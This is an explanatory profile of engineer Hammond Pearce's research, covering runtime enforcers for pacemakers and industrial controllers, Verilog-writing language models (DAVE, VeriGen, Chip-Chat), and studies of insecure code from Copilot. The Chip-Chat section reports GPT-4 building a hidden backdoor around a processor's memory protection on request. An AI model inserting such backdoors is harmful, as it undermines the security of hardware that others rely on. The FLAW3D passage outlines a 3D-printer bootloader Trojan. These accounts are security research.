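# Hammond Pearce: from embedded systems in Auckland to AI code security at UNSW Sydney

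## Auckland, 2014 to 2020: proving that control systems are safe and on time

Hammond Pearce is a New Zealand computer engineer who studies the security of hardware, software and AI-written code. He earned a bachelor's degree in 2014 and a doctorate in 2020, both in computer systems engineering at the University of Auckland. He began working at New York University (NYU) in 2020 and joined UNSW Sydney in 2023, where he is now a senior lecturer. His UNSW staff page, *Dr Hammond Pearce*, also lists jobs outside universities, including web development and contract work on battery electronics.

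Much of his published work since 2020 concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write prose and code. In New York, he and his colleagues made an LLM called DAVE by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on examples of one task. They trained DAVE to write Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits before manufacture.

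Pearce's doctoral work was on embedded systems, which are computers built into devices to do one fixed job, such as running a pacemaker or a factory valve. When the software senses and controls a physical process, engineers call the whole a cyber-physical system. Pearce worked on ways to prove that such a system will do nothing dangerous and will always react in time. His supervisor was Partha Roop, a specialist in the same problems. In *NASA dream comes true for engineering student*, a University of Auckland news item from May 2019, Pearce credits Roop with much of his success.

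### Function blocks and the late answer

Factories run largely on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read sensors and drive motors and valves. IEC 61499 is an international standard for programming them. Under the standard, an engineer draws the control program as a network of function blocks, each with ports for events and ports for data. A basic block contains a small state machine. When an event arrives, the block may move to a new state, run an algorithm and send out events. A composite block contains a network of other blocks, so an engineer can reuse a tested part inside a larger design.

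Pearce, Roop and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Function Blocks for Precision Timed Industrial Automation*, use a sawmill as their example. Its controller needs 28 function blocks and must, among other things, stop the blade when a sensor detects human skin. The commercial system they use as a model stops the saw within 5 milliseconds of contact. A controller with correct logic would still fail if it took 10 milliseconds to decide to stop the blade, because the blade would keep cutting in the meantime.

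The usual way to check timing is to run the program many times and note the slowest run. This is weak evidence, since the tests may never have taken the slowest path through the code. The alternative is to derive the worst-case execution time, the longest time that the program can take on a given processor, by analysing every path through it. This requires code whose paths a tool can trace and a processor whose timing it can predict. Modern industrial controllers often have neither, because they use general-purpose chips and operating systems designed for good average speed.

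Roop's group worked with synchronous function blocks, which divide time into ticks. In each tick the controller reads all its inputs, runs every block once and then sends all its outputs. A message from one block to another arrives only in the next tick, so the order in which the blocks run doesn't affect the result. To prove that the controller is always on time, it is then enough to show that its longest possible reaction time is shorter than the shortest gap between two inputs. Pearce, Matthew Kuo, Roop and Morteza Biglari-Abhari had already derived bounds on this reaction time in *RunSync* (2016), for blocks that shared a single processor.

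In a 2018 paper, Pearce's group reduced these bounds. The older compiler, which turned function blocks into C code, had increased them in two ways. Its code contained a loop that made analysis tools count the longest algorithms twice, although no real run could execute them twice, and it copied every signal around the network in every tick, even when the signal had not changed. The group wrote a new compiler, goFB, that removed the loop and copied data only when the matching event occurred. They also moved the program to a four-core processor with predictable timing and put its data in fast local memory. The sawmill's worst case fell from 1.63 milliseconds to 786 microseconds, and the average reduction over five test programs was 60%. The extra cores contributed only about 10%, because function blocks spend more time moving data than calculating. Some of the reduction may also come from the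 analysis rather than faster execution, since removing an impossible path lowers the bound without making the saw react sooner. Even so, a smaller bound leaves more of the 5 milliseconds for the brake.

### Runtime enforcement

A timing proof covers only the program that the engineer analysed, so it doesn't cover one that an attacker puts in its place. By 2019 Pearce was working on this problem too. His answer was runtime enforcement, in which a small trusted component sits between the controller and the physical process, checks inputs and outputs as the system runs, and corrects those that break a stated rule. The engineer then has to trust only that component, not the whole controller.

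PRETgroup's *easy-rte*, the open-source toolchain behind this work, includes a simple example. A robot moves on a table that extends from −10 to +10 in each direction, and its motors burn out if they receive any drive command other than −1, 0 or 1. When a faulty controller sends a command below −1, the enforcer replaces it with −1. When a command would carry the robot over the edge, the enforcer replaces it with 0, so the robot stays on the table.

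In every tick the enforcer works through the same steps:

1. It reads the sensor inputs, edits any that would break a rule, and passes them to the controller.
2. It receives the controller's commands, edits any that would break a rule, and passes them to the physical process.
3. It updates its own record of the system's state and timers.

Any edit must leave the system able to keep obeying the rules later, and one version of the method picks the permitted value closest to the original. Editing inputs matters because an attacker may falsify a sensor's readings without tampering with the controller.

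Pearce and his Auckland colleagues applied the method to pacemakers in *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019). By then, researchers had demonstrated several attacks on implanted devices. Encryption and certificates can keep attackers out, but they give no protection once an attacker gets past them. Roop and others had earlier proposed a wearable monitor that tracks the patient's heartbeat and sounds an alarm when the timing is wrong. In *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a talk that covers both designs, Roop (2021) gives an example in which two beats of the lower chambers must be at least 900 time units apart. When beats arrive at 208 and 451, the monitor reports a violation at 451, when the premature beat has already happened.

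An enforcer has to stop the pulse before it reaches the heart. The pacemaker senses natural beats in the atrium (an upper chamber) and the ventricle (a lower one), and can send a pacing pulse to either. Roop lists five rules, with intervals that doctors set for the patient:

- The pacemaker never paces both chambers at the same moment.
- A ventricular beat, natural or paced, follows an atrial beat within a set time.
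- An atrial beat, natural or paced, follows a ventricular beat within a set time.
- Two ventricular beats are never closer together than a set minimum.
- Two ventricular beats are never further apart than a set maximum.

If an attacker switches pacing off, the enforcer sends the missing pulse itself when a time limit runs out. If the attacker speeds pacing up, the enforcer blocks pulses that come sooner than the minimum gap allows. In Roop's worked example, that gap is three ticks. The heart beats once unaided, the controller issues four ventricular pulses, and the enforcer lets two through.

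Because the enforcer can change any signal, a fault or an attacker inside it could kill the patient. The 2019 design therefore puts the enforcer in hardware, which nobody can rewrite over a wireless link. The toolchain translates the rules into Verilog. A model checker, a program that searches all possible cases for a violation, then checks whether any input can move the circuit in one step from a permitted state to one that breaks a rule. If none can, and the circuit starts in a permitted state, it can never reach a forbidden one.

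By Roop's figures, one circuit that enforces all five rules uses 343 of the chip's basic logic units, and the checker verifies it in 0.08 seconds. The circuit adds at least 206 nanoseconds of delay and uses about 0.07 milliwatts of dynamic power at 100 kilohertz. Combining the same five rules another way takes 761 units and 12.6 seconds of checking, so circuit size and checking time depend a good deal on how the engineer composes the rules. The delay and power figures are estimates from chip-design software, not measurements on an implanted device.

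Roop also argues that the whole system's risk of failure shrinks to the risk that the enforcer fails, since the enforcer takes over when the pacemaker misbehaves. This is true only for the minimum service that the rules describe. If a doctor chooses the wrong intervals, the checker cannot detect the error, and the circuit will enforce those intervals.

In *Smart I/O Modules for Mitigating Cyber-Physical Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Pearce, Pinisetty and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to industrial equipment. They put enforcers into the input and output modules of programmable logic controllers, the last electronics that a command passes through before it reaches a machine. They assume that an attacker may already control the controller, and they design the enforcer to limit the physical damage. They report very small overheads on several benchmarks. Both papers are security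 research, which Pearce had begun before he turned to language models.

Pearce has continued this work. *Mitigation of Cyber-physical Attacks in Industry 4.0 using Secure Function Blocks* (Wu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Pearce and Roop, combines the two strands of the Auckland research. It describes a compiler that turns security rules written in the easy-rte language into ordinary IEC 61499 function blocks, which an engineer can place between a plant and its controllers without changing the standard. The team tested it on a model of a three-tank water treatment system, adding attacks on the sensors to an existing set of attacks on the controllers' commands.

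### Putting a time limit on a neural network

By the late 2010s, engineers wanted to use neural networks as controllers in vehicles and power grids, but the popular software for running them was almost impossible to time. Roop, Pearce and Monadjem (2018), in *Synchronous neural networks for cyber-physical systems*, made a first attempt at solving this, using a synchronous programming language and a processor with predictable timing. Their approach did not work for every type of network.

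Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, found a simpler route. They start from the observation that an ordinary feed-forward network is only a long piece of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by fixed weights w, adds a constant b and puts the sum through a function f:

output = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A trained neural network has a fixed number of units and connections, so the number of multiplications is known in advance. Standard tools still make its running time hard to predict. TensorFlow Lite, which engineers often use to run networks on small devices, needs an operating system and sometimes pauses to clean up memory, and an analyst cannot put a firm limit on the time either takes.

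Their tool, Keras2C, converts a trained neural network into C code that does only that network's arithmetic. An engineer first trains and tests the network in Keras, a widely used software library, and saves its structure and weights. Keras2C uses these to generate code that has fixed-length loops and runs without an operating system. A compiler then translates the code for Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, and an existing analysis tool calculates the worst-case execution time.

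The main test was a small self-driving race car that uses a laser scanner to find its way around a track 1.5 metres wide. Its network has 24,320 connections. The car reaches 2.4 metres per second and needs a new steering command every 100 milliseconds, or every 24 centimetres at top speed. One missed deadline introduces an error, and repeated misses can cause a crash. On a Patmos core at 50 megahertz, the network takes at most 82.83 milliseconds in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number has a set number of digits after the point, so it always meets the deadline.

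Changing only the number format to floating point, where the position of the point varies, raises the bound to 3,235.39 milliseconds, enough time for the car to travel nearly eight metres. The time for a floating-point operation is hard to predict, so the analysis has to assume the worst at each step. The network may take less time in practice, but the bound is too loose to prove that it will finish on time.

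The 82.83-millisecond figure covers only timing. A network that responded within 80 milliseconds would pass the same test even if it steered the car into a wall. Evidence about steering has to come from the usual testing in Keras or from a separate proof, such as the one another group had attempted for this car by working out which positions it could reach. Pearce and colleagues also do not report whether rounding in fixed-point arithmetic changes how the car drives.

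The Keras2C code gave up average speed for more predictable timing. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer, the group ran each network a million times in both systems. For the race car, TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster on average, at 0.096 milliseconds against 0.98, but its slowest run took 2.269 milliseconds, compared with 1.401 for Keras2C. These are measured times, so they don't rule out slower runs. Network size also limited the approach. For LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 60,000 parameters, the fixed-point bound on Patmos was 751.84 milliseconds, far too slow for the car.

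### Ten weeks at NASA

In mid-2019 Pearce left this work for an internship at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He was one of four students whom New Zealand chose from about 200 applicants for its first Space Scholarships. The University of Auckland's *NASA thrill for Hammond Pearce* (2019) reports that he worked in the centre's Intelligent Robotics Group, where he looked for ways to control a robot called SUPERball.

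SUPERball is a ball-shaped robot about two metres tall, made of six rigid rods and a web of cables under tension, with room for a payload in the middle. Motors tip the robot over and roll it by shortening and lengthening the cables. It can survive hard knocks and cross rough ground, which makes it attractive for the Moon or Mars, but it is very hard to steer. In *2019 NASA Summer Interns* (2019), a set of video diaries published by New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), Pearce explains that his part was to find gaits, or patterns of cable movements that would carry the robot from one place to another.

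He built the controller around a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. The controller was open-loop, meaning it played out its pattern of movements without using sensors to correct them. He told Engineering NZ, the engineers' professional body, that he first tuned it on his computer until it worked in simulation. The team then tried it on the real robot at the Roverscape, an 11,500-square-metre outdoor site with a gravelly surface like Mars's. The robot rolled across the ground without much difficulty.

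The demonstration succeeded, but it is much weaker evidence than the proofs Pearce was writing in Auckland. He called the project a proof of concept. The published accounts give no distances or failure rates, and no comparison with NASA's earlier methods, which he said "kind of work and kind of don't". He saw the project as a case study he could reuse in research on safety-critical control.

In the same interview, published in December 2019, Pearce said he wanted a postdoctoral research post after his doctorate and eventually a professorship, possibly at a university in the United States. He did not necessarily expect the work to involve space or robots.

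## New York, 2020 to 2023: teaching language models to design chips

Within a year of that interview, Pearce had the postdoctoral job he wanted. He started at NYU as a postdoctoral associate, later became a research assistant professor, and left after three years, according to *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”*, a news item from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. He is still a visiting scientist at the university.

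Two preprints from 2020 show Pearce's research changing subject. The first, on Keras2C, appeared in August and came out of the Auckland work, which treated neural networks as controllers whose timing engineers had to prove. The second, *DAVE* by Pearce, Tan and Karri (2020), followed within weeks and lists his affiliation as NYU. In New York, he began using neural networks to write hardware designs.

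Pearce worked at NYU's Center for Cybersecurity, which Ramesh Karri, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, co-founded and co-chairs. Karri co-wrote all of Pearce's main chip-design papers there, as well as the paper on FLAW3D, an attack on 3D printers. Benjamin Tan, who was at NYU in 2020 and had moved to the University of Calgary by 2022, worked on DAVE and its successor, VeriGen. Siddharth Garg, from Karri's department, worked on VeriGen and on Chip-Chat, an experiment in designing a processor by conversation. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist, also worked on VeriGen, and he studied the security of code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, with Pearce, Karri and Tan.

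### DAVE

A chip design usually starts as a description in English, which engineers translate into Verilog by hand. Pearce, Tan and Karri wanted to know whether a language model could translate English into Verilog as it would into French. They began with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, that had 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-2 had already learned ordinary English from about eight million web pages, so they expected it to need only examples of the new task.

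The model needed thousands of training examples, each pairing an English task with its correct Verilog answer. The Verilog available online was unstructured and uneven in quality, so the group wrote a program to make the pairs, borrowing the idea from software that sets and marks quiz questions for students. The program picks a kind of task and its details, such as signal names. It then chooses a template made up of an English sentence and a piece of Verilog, and fills in the matching blanks in both. Where the English has "or", for example, the Verilog has the symbol |.

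The tasks were of a beginner's textbook standard. Some asked for an output computed directly from the inputs, some for a register, which stores a value, and some for a circuit that steps through a fixed sequence. Many templates spelled out the logic. Others described a situation and left the logic to the model. One of these concerned a car with four door sensors and a warning light, all "active-low", meaning that a signal of 0 stands for an open door or a lit lamp. The light had to come on when any door was open. DAVE produced:

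`assign l = a & b & c & d`

This is correct because AND gives 0 whenever at least one input is 0. It is less obvious than it looks, since the word "any" normally suggests OR.

But DAVE had trained on that template and might just have learned which words go where, so the group kept eight templates out of the training data and used them to test the model on unfamiliar sentences.

The group counted DAVE's answer as correct only if it matched the template's own answer exactly, ignoring spaces. This method can mark a correct answer wrong. If the template gives `a | b` and the model writes `b | a`, the circuit is the same but the similarity is 0.833. When the group read through the answers marked wrong, though, they found none that were correct but written differently. DAVE had learned the template program's conventions, including the order in which it listed signals.

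The model gave the correct answer in 94.8% of all tests. Adding up the paper's detailed results shows how much this figure depends on the mix of questions:

| | Templates used in training | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 5,366 of 5,400 (99.4%) | 1,228 of 1,300 (94.5%) |
| Two to four tasks combined | 130 of 250 (52%) | 103 of 250 (41.2%) |

Three quarters of the tests were single tasks from familiar templates. Combined tasks, which most resembled real designs, made up only 7%, so failing more than half of them barely lowered the average.

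New wording lowered DAVE's accuracy somewhat, mostly in one sequence template where it kept mixing up two control signals. Combining tasks lowered it far more. Some loss was inevitable because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, but a model that gets 98% of single tasks right should get about 92% of groups of four right if its errors are independent. DAVE got about half right, even with familiar templates and after training on 5,000 combined examples. Its wrong answers usually had the right structure but the wrong operators or signal names, and a wrong signal name connects a wire to the wrong place in the circuit.

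The group suspected that their way of joining unrelated tasks was partly to blame. They also acknowledged that DAVE never had to invent a signal that was not named or described in the English, and that each task had only one accepted answer. Chip-Chat, which Pearce co-wrote in 2023, said more bluntly that DAVE did not generalise to unfamiliar tasks because it had too little training data.

The plans at the end of the DAVE paper already included tuning the model to write security assertions, which are statements about a circuit that must always hold and that a tool can check. Pearce, Tan, Karri, Dolan-Gavitt and others returned to this idea in *(Security) Assertions by Large Language Models*, which UNSW Sydney lists among Pearce's 2024 journal articles.

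### "They savaged it"

DAVE soon drew criticism from the technology press. Hackaday's *I'm Sorry Dave, You Shouldn't Write Verilog* (2020), published on 4 September, questioned whether it was "more than a parlor trick". Its main objection was that an engineer who can describe a circuit in English precisely enough for DAVE has already done the hard part, and that Verilog exists because it is shorter and less ambiguous than English. Hackaday compared the project to COBOL, an old business programming language whose English-like commands never turned ordinary people into programmers.

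In *Dave, I Really Think I'm Entitled to an Answer to That Question*, Bild tried the public demonstration instead. DAVE correctly answered a sample task that asked it to check that 'a' and 'b' were both "true". When Bild reworded this as a check that both were "1", DAVE answered `1 & b`. It responded to a request to set a variable to 7 with an expression involving two signals Bild had never mentioned.

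Three prompts are a small test, but they revealed the weakness immediately. Unlike the held-out templates, they departed from the template format entirely. A larger model with better training data might fix the weakness. Hackaday's objection is harder to resolve, because even a better model cannot determine what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean.

Pearce told UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) that this was the first time a technology magazine had written about his work, "even though they savaged it", and that he was delighted to be doing something people read about. The UNSW article calls DAVE a turning point for him.

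### A Trojan in a 3D printer

Pearce also kept working on physical machines. For *FLAW3D* (2021), Pearce, Yanamandra and colleagues hid malicious code in a 3D printer's bootloader, the small program that installs the printer's main software and starts it. The code took up fewer than 1,700 of the roughly 2,400 bytes available, and it edits print commands as they arrive. One version reduces the amount of plastic, which is easy to catch because the part is lighter. Another skips some strokes in the middle of the job and lets the printer deposit the missing plastic on the next one, so the part looks normal and its weight changes by no more than 2%. Across the two attacks, test pieces lost up to half their strength. An engineer who reads the printer's software back to check it sees nothing wrong, because the bootloader handles the request and removes its changes from the copy it sends. Reading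 the bootloader itself with separate programming hardware would expose the malicious code. The design resembles one of Pearce's runtime enforcers, but it edits commands to cause harm rather than prevent it.

### VeriGen

For its next model, the group used Verilog written by people instead of program-assembled sentences like those used to train DAVE. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), which Pearce co-wrote with Tan, Karri, Garg and Dolan-Gavitt, among others, describes the first version of this work. The group collected Verilog files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had about 50,000 left after removing duplicates and very long files. They also extracted text from 70 Verilog textbooks. They then fine-tuned five existing models, the largest being CodeGen-16B, a 16-billion-parameter model from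 the software company Salesforce.

They also replaced the marking scheme. There were now 17 problems, from a plain wire to a state machine that waits for two signals in either order. A compiler checked that each answer was valid Verilog, then a test bench fed the circuit inputs and checked its outputs. This method accepted any correct design, however the model wrote it, and caught code that looked fine but did the wrong thing, such as a counter that should return to 1 after reaching 12 but keeps going. For the simplest circuits, the tests covered every possible input. A small memory would have needed more than 16,000 tests, so for harder problems the group tested only selected cases and could in principle have missed an error.

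The fine-tuned CodeGen-16B produced working code 41.9% of the time, against 35.4% for code-davinci-002, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. Each figure is from the randomness setting that worked best for that model. The test had 17 classroom-style problems, a small sample for ranking two models 6.5 percentage points apart. The evidence that fine-tuning helps is stronger, because every fine-tuned model beat its original version. NYU Tandon reports a rise from 1.09% to 27% in the share of correct code, evidently averaged differently.

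Some of the results support Hackaday's complaint. The group wrote each prompt at three levels of detail, the most detailed of which was close to program code. Terse prompts produced fewer correct circuits, so people still needed to write precise instructions.

The longer journal version, *VeriGen*, won the 2024 best paper award of *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems*. The group released the model openly. NYU has since developed an improved family of models called CL Verilog and given it to chip companies, including Qualcomm and NXP, to evaluate.

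### Chip-Chat

VeriGen continued code that someone had already started. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, could take instructions and respond to complaints, and Pearce wanted to see how useful this would be to an engineer. *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a small processor that Pearce designed in conversation with GPT-4.

The design had to fit on a shared chip run by Tiny Tapeout, a scheme that lets many people manufacture small circuits cheaply. This allowed about 1,000 basic logic cells, eight input bits and eight output bits. Pearce opened by explaining these limits, proposing a simple 8-bit processor and asking how they should begin. From there the work divided as follows:

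- GPT-4 produced most of the specification, including the list of instructions the processor would obey, and wrote all of the processor's Verilog.
- Pearce chose what to tackle next, judged the answers, and copied the growing specification from one conversation to another, since GPT-4 could not see earlier ones.
- Pearce also wrote the tests and the outer file that connected the processor to the rest of the chip.
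- Ordinary design software turned the Verilog into a physical layout.

The job took 125 messages. Pearce also had GPT-4 regenerate answers 65 times, 57 of them in the first eight of 18 topics, before he had much practice. His request for the outline of the control unit needed eleven attempts, and the final answer still lacked some connections. Fixing bugs took only 19 messages. Given OpenAI's limit on how often he could send messages, the job required 22.8 hours of access to the model.

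GPT-4 failed at checking its own work. Its test benches were repeatedly implausible, and many would not compile, which the group put down to a shortage of good public examples. It could not write useful programs for the new processor either, so testing the design required someone who could. Pearce wrote the programs by hand and used them to test all 24 instructions, in simulation and on a reprogrammable chip.

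Chip-Chat describes Pearce as an experienced hardware engineer, but he told Hertz (2023), in *Exclusive Interview*, that he was no expert in chip design and that this was the first chip he had ever designed. Both descriptions are fair, because he had been turning safety rules into Verilog circuits since his doctorate but had never sent a chip of his own to a factory. Garg has suggested that the method might let a biologist with no training make a chip, but Chip-Chat doesn't test that. It also can't measure how much time GPT-4 saved Pearce, because it covers only one engineer and one processor. It calls for a larger user study to find out.

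The group believed this was the first time anyone had sent a chip for manufacture with all its hardware code written by AI. That processor, QTcore-A1, had 17 bytes of working memory. Pearce then made a bigger one, QTcore-C1, for a contest run by Efabless, a company that helped people design and manufacture their own chips. Entrants had three weeks to produce an open-source design with generative AI. Six designs met all the criteria, according to an account on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. Outside judges scored them on completeness, documentation, technical merit and interest to the community. In June 2023 Efabless (2023) announced that Pearce had won "by the slimmest of margins". As part of the prize, Efabless had the chip made.

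QTcore-C1 has 256 bytes of memory, a timer, and a protection scheme that can stop the processor from running code in chosen parts of memory. Pearce explains in *QTCore-C1* that he deliberately avoided standard processor designs because GPT-4 would have seen open-source versions of them in training, and he wanted to know what it could do with something new.

Pearce added the memory protection mainly as a security experiment. He then asked GPT-4 to build a backdoor, a hidden way around it, and GPT-4 did. He took this as a sign that the model had some grasp of security and could also undermine it. The result showed how an attacker could use the same tool that had just helped him win. But it was one request to one model, made by the owner of the design, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would agree.

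### AI chip design in 2026

DAVE is now one of many language models specialised for Verilog. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, lists more than twenty, most of them built on far newer base models than DAVE's GPT-2. Training methods have also changed. VeriReason (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and test-bench results guide its further training. Researchers are also moving beyond text prompts to circuit diagrams, and *CircuitWeave* (2026), which presents a system for mixed kinds of input, still cites VeriGen. By late 2023, Synopsys, Cadence and Nvidia had all announced plans to build language models into chip design.

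In February 2026, Pearce told UNSW that models could do hardware work but often made mistakes, and that even he had missed some, sending flawed designs to be made and ending up with devices that didn't work. He said hardware was harder for AI than software because there are far fewer hardware designs to learn from, and because some hardware faults show up only after the device is built, whereas a programmer can run code at once. Training against test benches helps with the shortage of examples, because a model can learn from its own attempts as well as from other people's code. It helps less with faults that show up after the device is built, since a simulator catches only the faults it models.

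## New York, 2021 to 2023: experiments on the security of AI-written code

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a family of models that OpenAI had made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on code from GitHub. GPT-3 was a larger successor to the model behind DAVE. Pearce told UNSW that after Copilot's release his group began looking at the security of its code and found that it was "pretty bad".

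They had reason to expect this, because a language model continues a piece of code in the most likely way, which may not be the safest, and much of the public code on GitHub contains security flaws. GitHub acknowledged the problem when it launched Copilot. OpenAI had tested early Codex models for only one kind of flaw, weak encryption settings, and recommended a larger study.

Pearce's group did that study and followed it with two more. He says the three papers "really defined a lot of the early work" on the security of these models.

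### Asleep at the Keyboard

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues based their tests on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of security flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the list and gives each type a number. Broad types are divided into narrower ones. For example, CWE-20 covers programs that fail to check their input properly, and CWE-1284, a narrower type within it, covers those that fail to check a quantity, such as the number of items in a shopping list.

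MITRE also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous types. The group used 18 types from the 2021 list and left out seven, mostly because nobody could detect them reliably from a single file of code. They then worked as follows:

1. For each type they wrote three scenarios. A scenario was a short, unfinished program that was free of the flaw, but that a programmer could easily finish in a way that introduced it.
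2. They placed the cursor at the gap and asked Copilot for 25 ways to fill it.
3. They discarded duplicates and any code that would not compile, after automatically correcting small slips such as a missing bracket.
4. They checked most of the remaining programs with CodeQL, GitHub's own tool for finding known patterns of flaw, and the rest by hand.

In each scenario, the researchers looked only for the targeted flaw and counted it only if it was definitely present. They did not check whether the code worked as intended.

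One scenario tested for CWE-787, which means writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. The unfinished program, in C, picks three random numbers and ends with a comment asking for them as text. For the first number, Copilot's top suggestion was:

`char s1[32];`

`sprintf(s1, "%f", a);`

The first line reserves space for 32 characters, and the second writes the number into that space. Numbers of this type can take up to 47 characters, plus one to mark the end, and `sprintf` doesn't stop when the space runs out. The extra characters would overwrite whatever came next in memory, and attackers can sometimes use such an error to take over a program. The group therefore counted the suggestion as vulnerable, along with eight of the other 18.

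In this program, though, the overflow could not happen on an ordinary PC. The numbers come from C's `rand` function, which returns at most 2,147,483,647 there, and that takes only 17 characters to print. The group had said they were counting weaknesses, not working out whether an attacker could exploit them. The suggestion is still bad practice, because the same two lines would be dangerous if the number came from a user.

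They also wrote 17 versions of a single database task to see how wording affected the result, and 18 Verilog scenarios based on MITRE's newer list of hardware flaws.

| Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in C | 513 | 258 (50.3%) |
| 29 in Python | 571 | 219 (38.4%) |
| 17 versions of one Python task | 407 | 152 (37.3%) |
| 18 in Verilog | 198 | 56 (28.3%) |

About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 35 of the 89 scenarios, which matters because a beginner is likely to accept the first answer. The low rate for Verilog is weak evidence that Copilot writes the language securely, because it often mixed in features of other languages and produced few valid programs.

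The rate also varied widely between types of flaw. In one scenario, all 24 programs used a block of memory without checking that the computer had provided it. Only 19% of programs let an attacker plant code in a web page. When a scenario asked for a way to store passwords, Copilot often suggested MD5, a once-standard method that is no longer safe. Old code that uses MD5 is still on GitHub, so a model trained on GitHub code learns outdated methods along with good ones.

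The database task tested for SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type something that changes the command. In the basic version, which removes an email address from a mailing list, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs had this flaw. The group then changed one thing at a time:

- With a safe database function already in the file, none of 18 programs was vulnerable.
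- With a vulnerable function there instead, 17 of 18 were.
- With a comment saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw, 12 of 25 were.
- With the name of a well-known Python programmer as author, 4 of 25 were. With Pearce's name, it was 11 of 24.

The effect of the neighbouring function is far too large to be due to chance, and it fits how the model works, since the most likely continuation of careless code is more careless code. The result for Pearce's name is poor evidence, because with about 25 programs in each version, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. The group warned that their samples might be too small for statistical conclusions.

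UNSW Sydney says Pearce has won a distinguished paper award from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The university does not name the winning paper, and Pearce has published at the symposium more than once. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, republished the Copilot study in 2025.

### Asking the models for repairs

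A model that has learned from both flawed and corrected code might be able to repair flawed code. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested whether seven models could do this "zero-shot", meaning without special training for the task. Five were commercial models from the companies OpenAI and AI21, one was an open model, and the group trained the last themselves on C and C++ code.

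These models could only continue a text, so the group had to present a repair as a continuation. In the fuller versions of the prompt, their software turned the faulty code into a comment under the word "BUG" and ended the prompt with the word "FIXED", so that the model was likely to continue with a corrected version. The software then pasted the model's answer back into the program and tested whether the program still worked and whether the flaw was gone.

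| Source of the flawed programs | Programs | Patches generated | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Codex | 117 | 58,500 | 3,688 (6.3%) |
| Written by the group | 7 | 10,000 | 2,796 (28.0%) |
| Real open-source projects | 12 | 19,600 | 982 (5.0%) |

The 12 real flaws were listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws in real products. They came from three software libraries, two for image files and one for XML, a common data format. At least one patch passed the tests for each of the group's own seven programs and for 8 of the 12 real flaws. ExtractFix, an older repair tool that uses formal analysis, had fixed 10 of the 12.

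The models repaired eight of the 12 real flaws, but they had more than 1,600 attempts at each on average, and a flaw counted as repaired if one attempt passed the tests. The group also told the models where to make each change, based on where the original developers had made theirs. For each flaw, the group read each model's highest-confidence passing patch, if it had one. Their published ratings cover 38 patches, of which they judged only 14 reasonable. For two of the eight flaws counted as repaired, they found no reasonable patch among those they read. Some patches stopped the original crash but introduced new bugs that the project's own tests didn't catch.

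Real projects were harder partly because of their size. One file had 15,700 lines, and the models could read only a small part of it at once. They did best when the repair was short and local. In one of the image libraries, a loop copied the layers of an image into a fixed number of slots without checking how many layers there were. A Codex model added a condition that stopped the loop at the last slot, which was equivalent to the developers' fix. The model may have learned this fix from its training data. The group found the correct fix in the training data of their own small model, and suspected that the commercial models had benefited in the same way.

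They concluded that the models were not yet ready for real repair work. Researchers have since made the tests stricter. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), they attacked each patched program with a working exploit. Most models scored below 0.20, and GPT-4o fixed no flaws. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did better than versions of the same models that did not. Newer models have replaced all of these, and systems such as *EviRepair* (2026) now assign repairs to agents, which can use tools and work in several steps.

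### Lost at C

The Copilot study used scenarios chosen for their security risk, so its 40% figure did not estimate how often Copilot's code was flawed in ordinary use. The study also lacked a comparison with human programmers, who write insecure code without any help and can reject or correct a bad suggestion.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) aimed to fill these gaps with a randomised experiment. It cites another study in which Copilot's answers to general programming problems had certain security flaws only about 2% of the time. That study used different problems and a different checking tool, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference gives some idea of how much the choice of problems matters.

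In the experiment, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C by completing 11 functions, such as adding an item, removing one, or saving the list to a file. Half had an assistant that worked like Copilot and used a small, fast Codex model, and half had none. The program stored the list as a chain in which each item holds the memory address of the next. In C, programmers must manage those addresses themselves, and mistakes with them cause many serious security flaws.

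Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours reading all the code together, without knowing which group had written it. They counted the flaws per line in each student's code, paying particular attention to "severe" flaws, meaning types on MITRE's top 25 list.

Their main test was for non-inferiority, a method that medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. It starts from the assumption that the assistant does make things much worse:

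average with assistant > 1.10 × average without assistant

If the data are very unlikely under that assumption, the researchers can reject it. They chose the 10% margin because it was common in medical trials, and said there was no agreed figure for software. The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. It was 0.06 for functions that also passed basic tests, just above the cut-off, although the assisted group's average for those functions was 22% lower.

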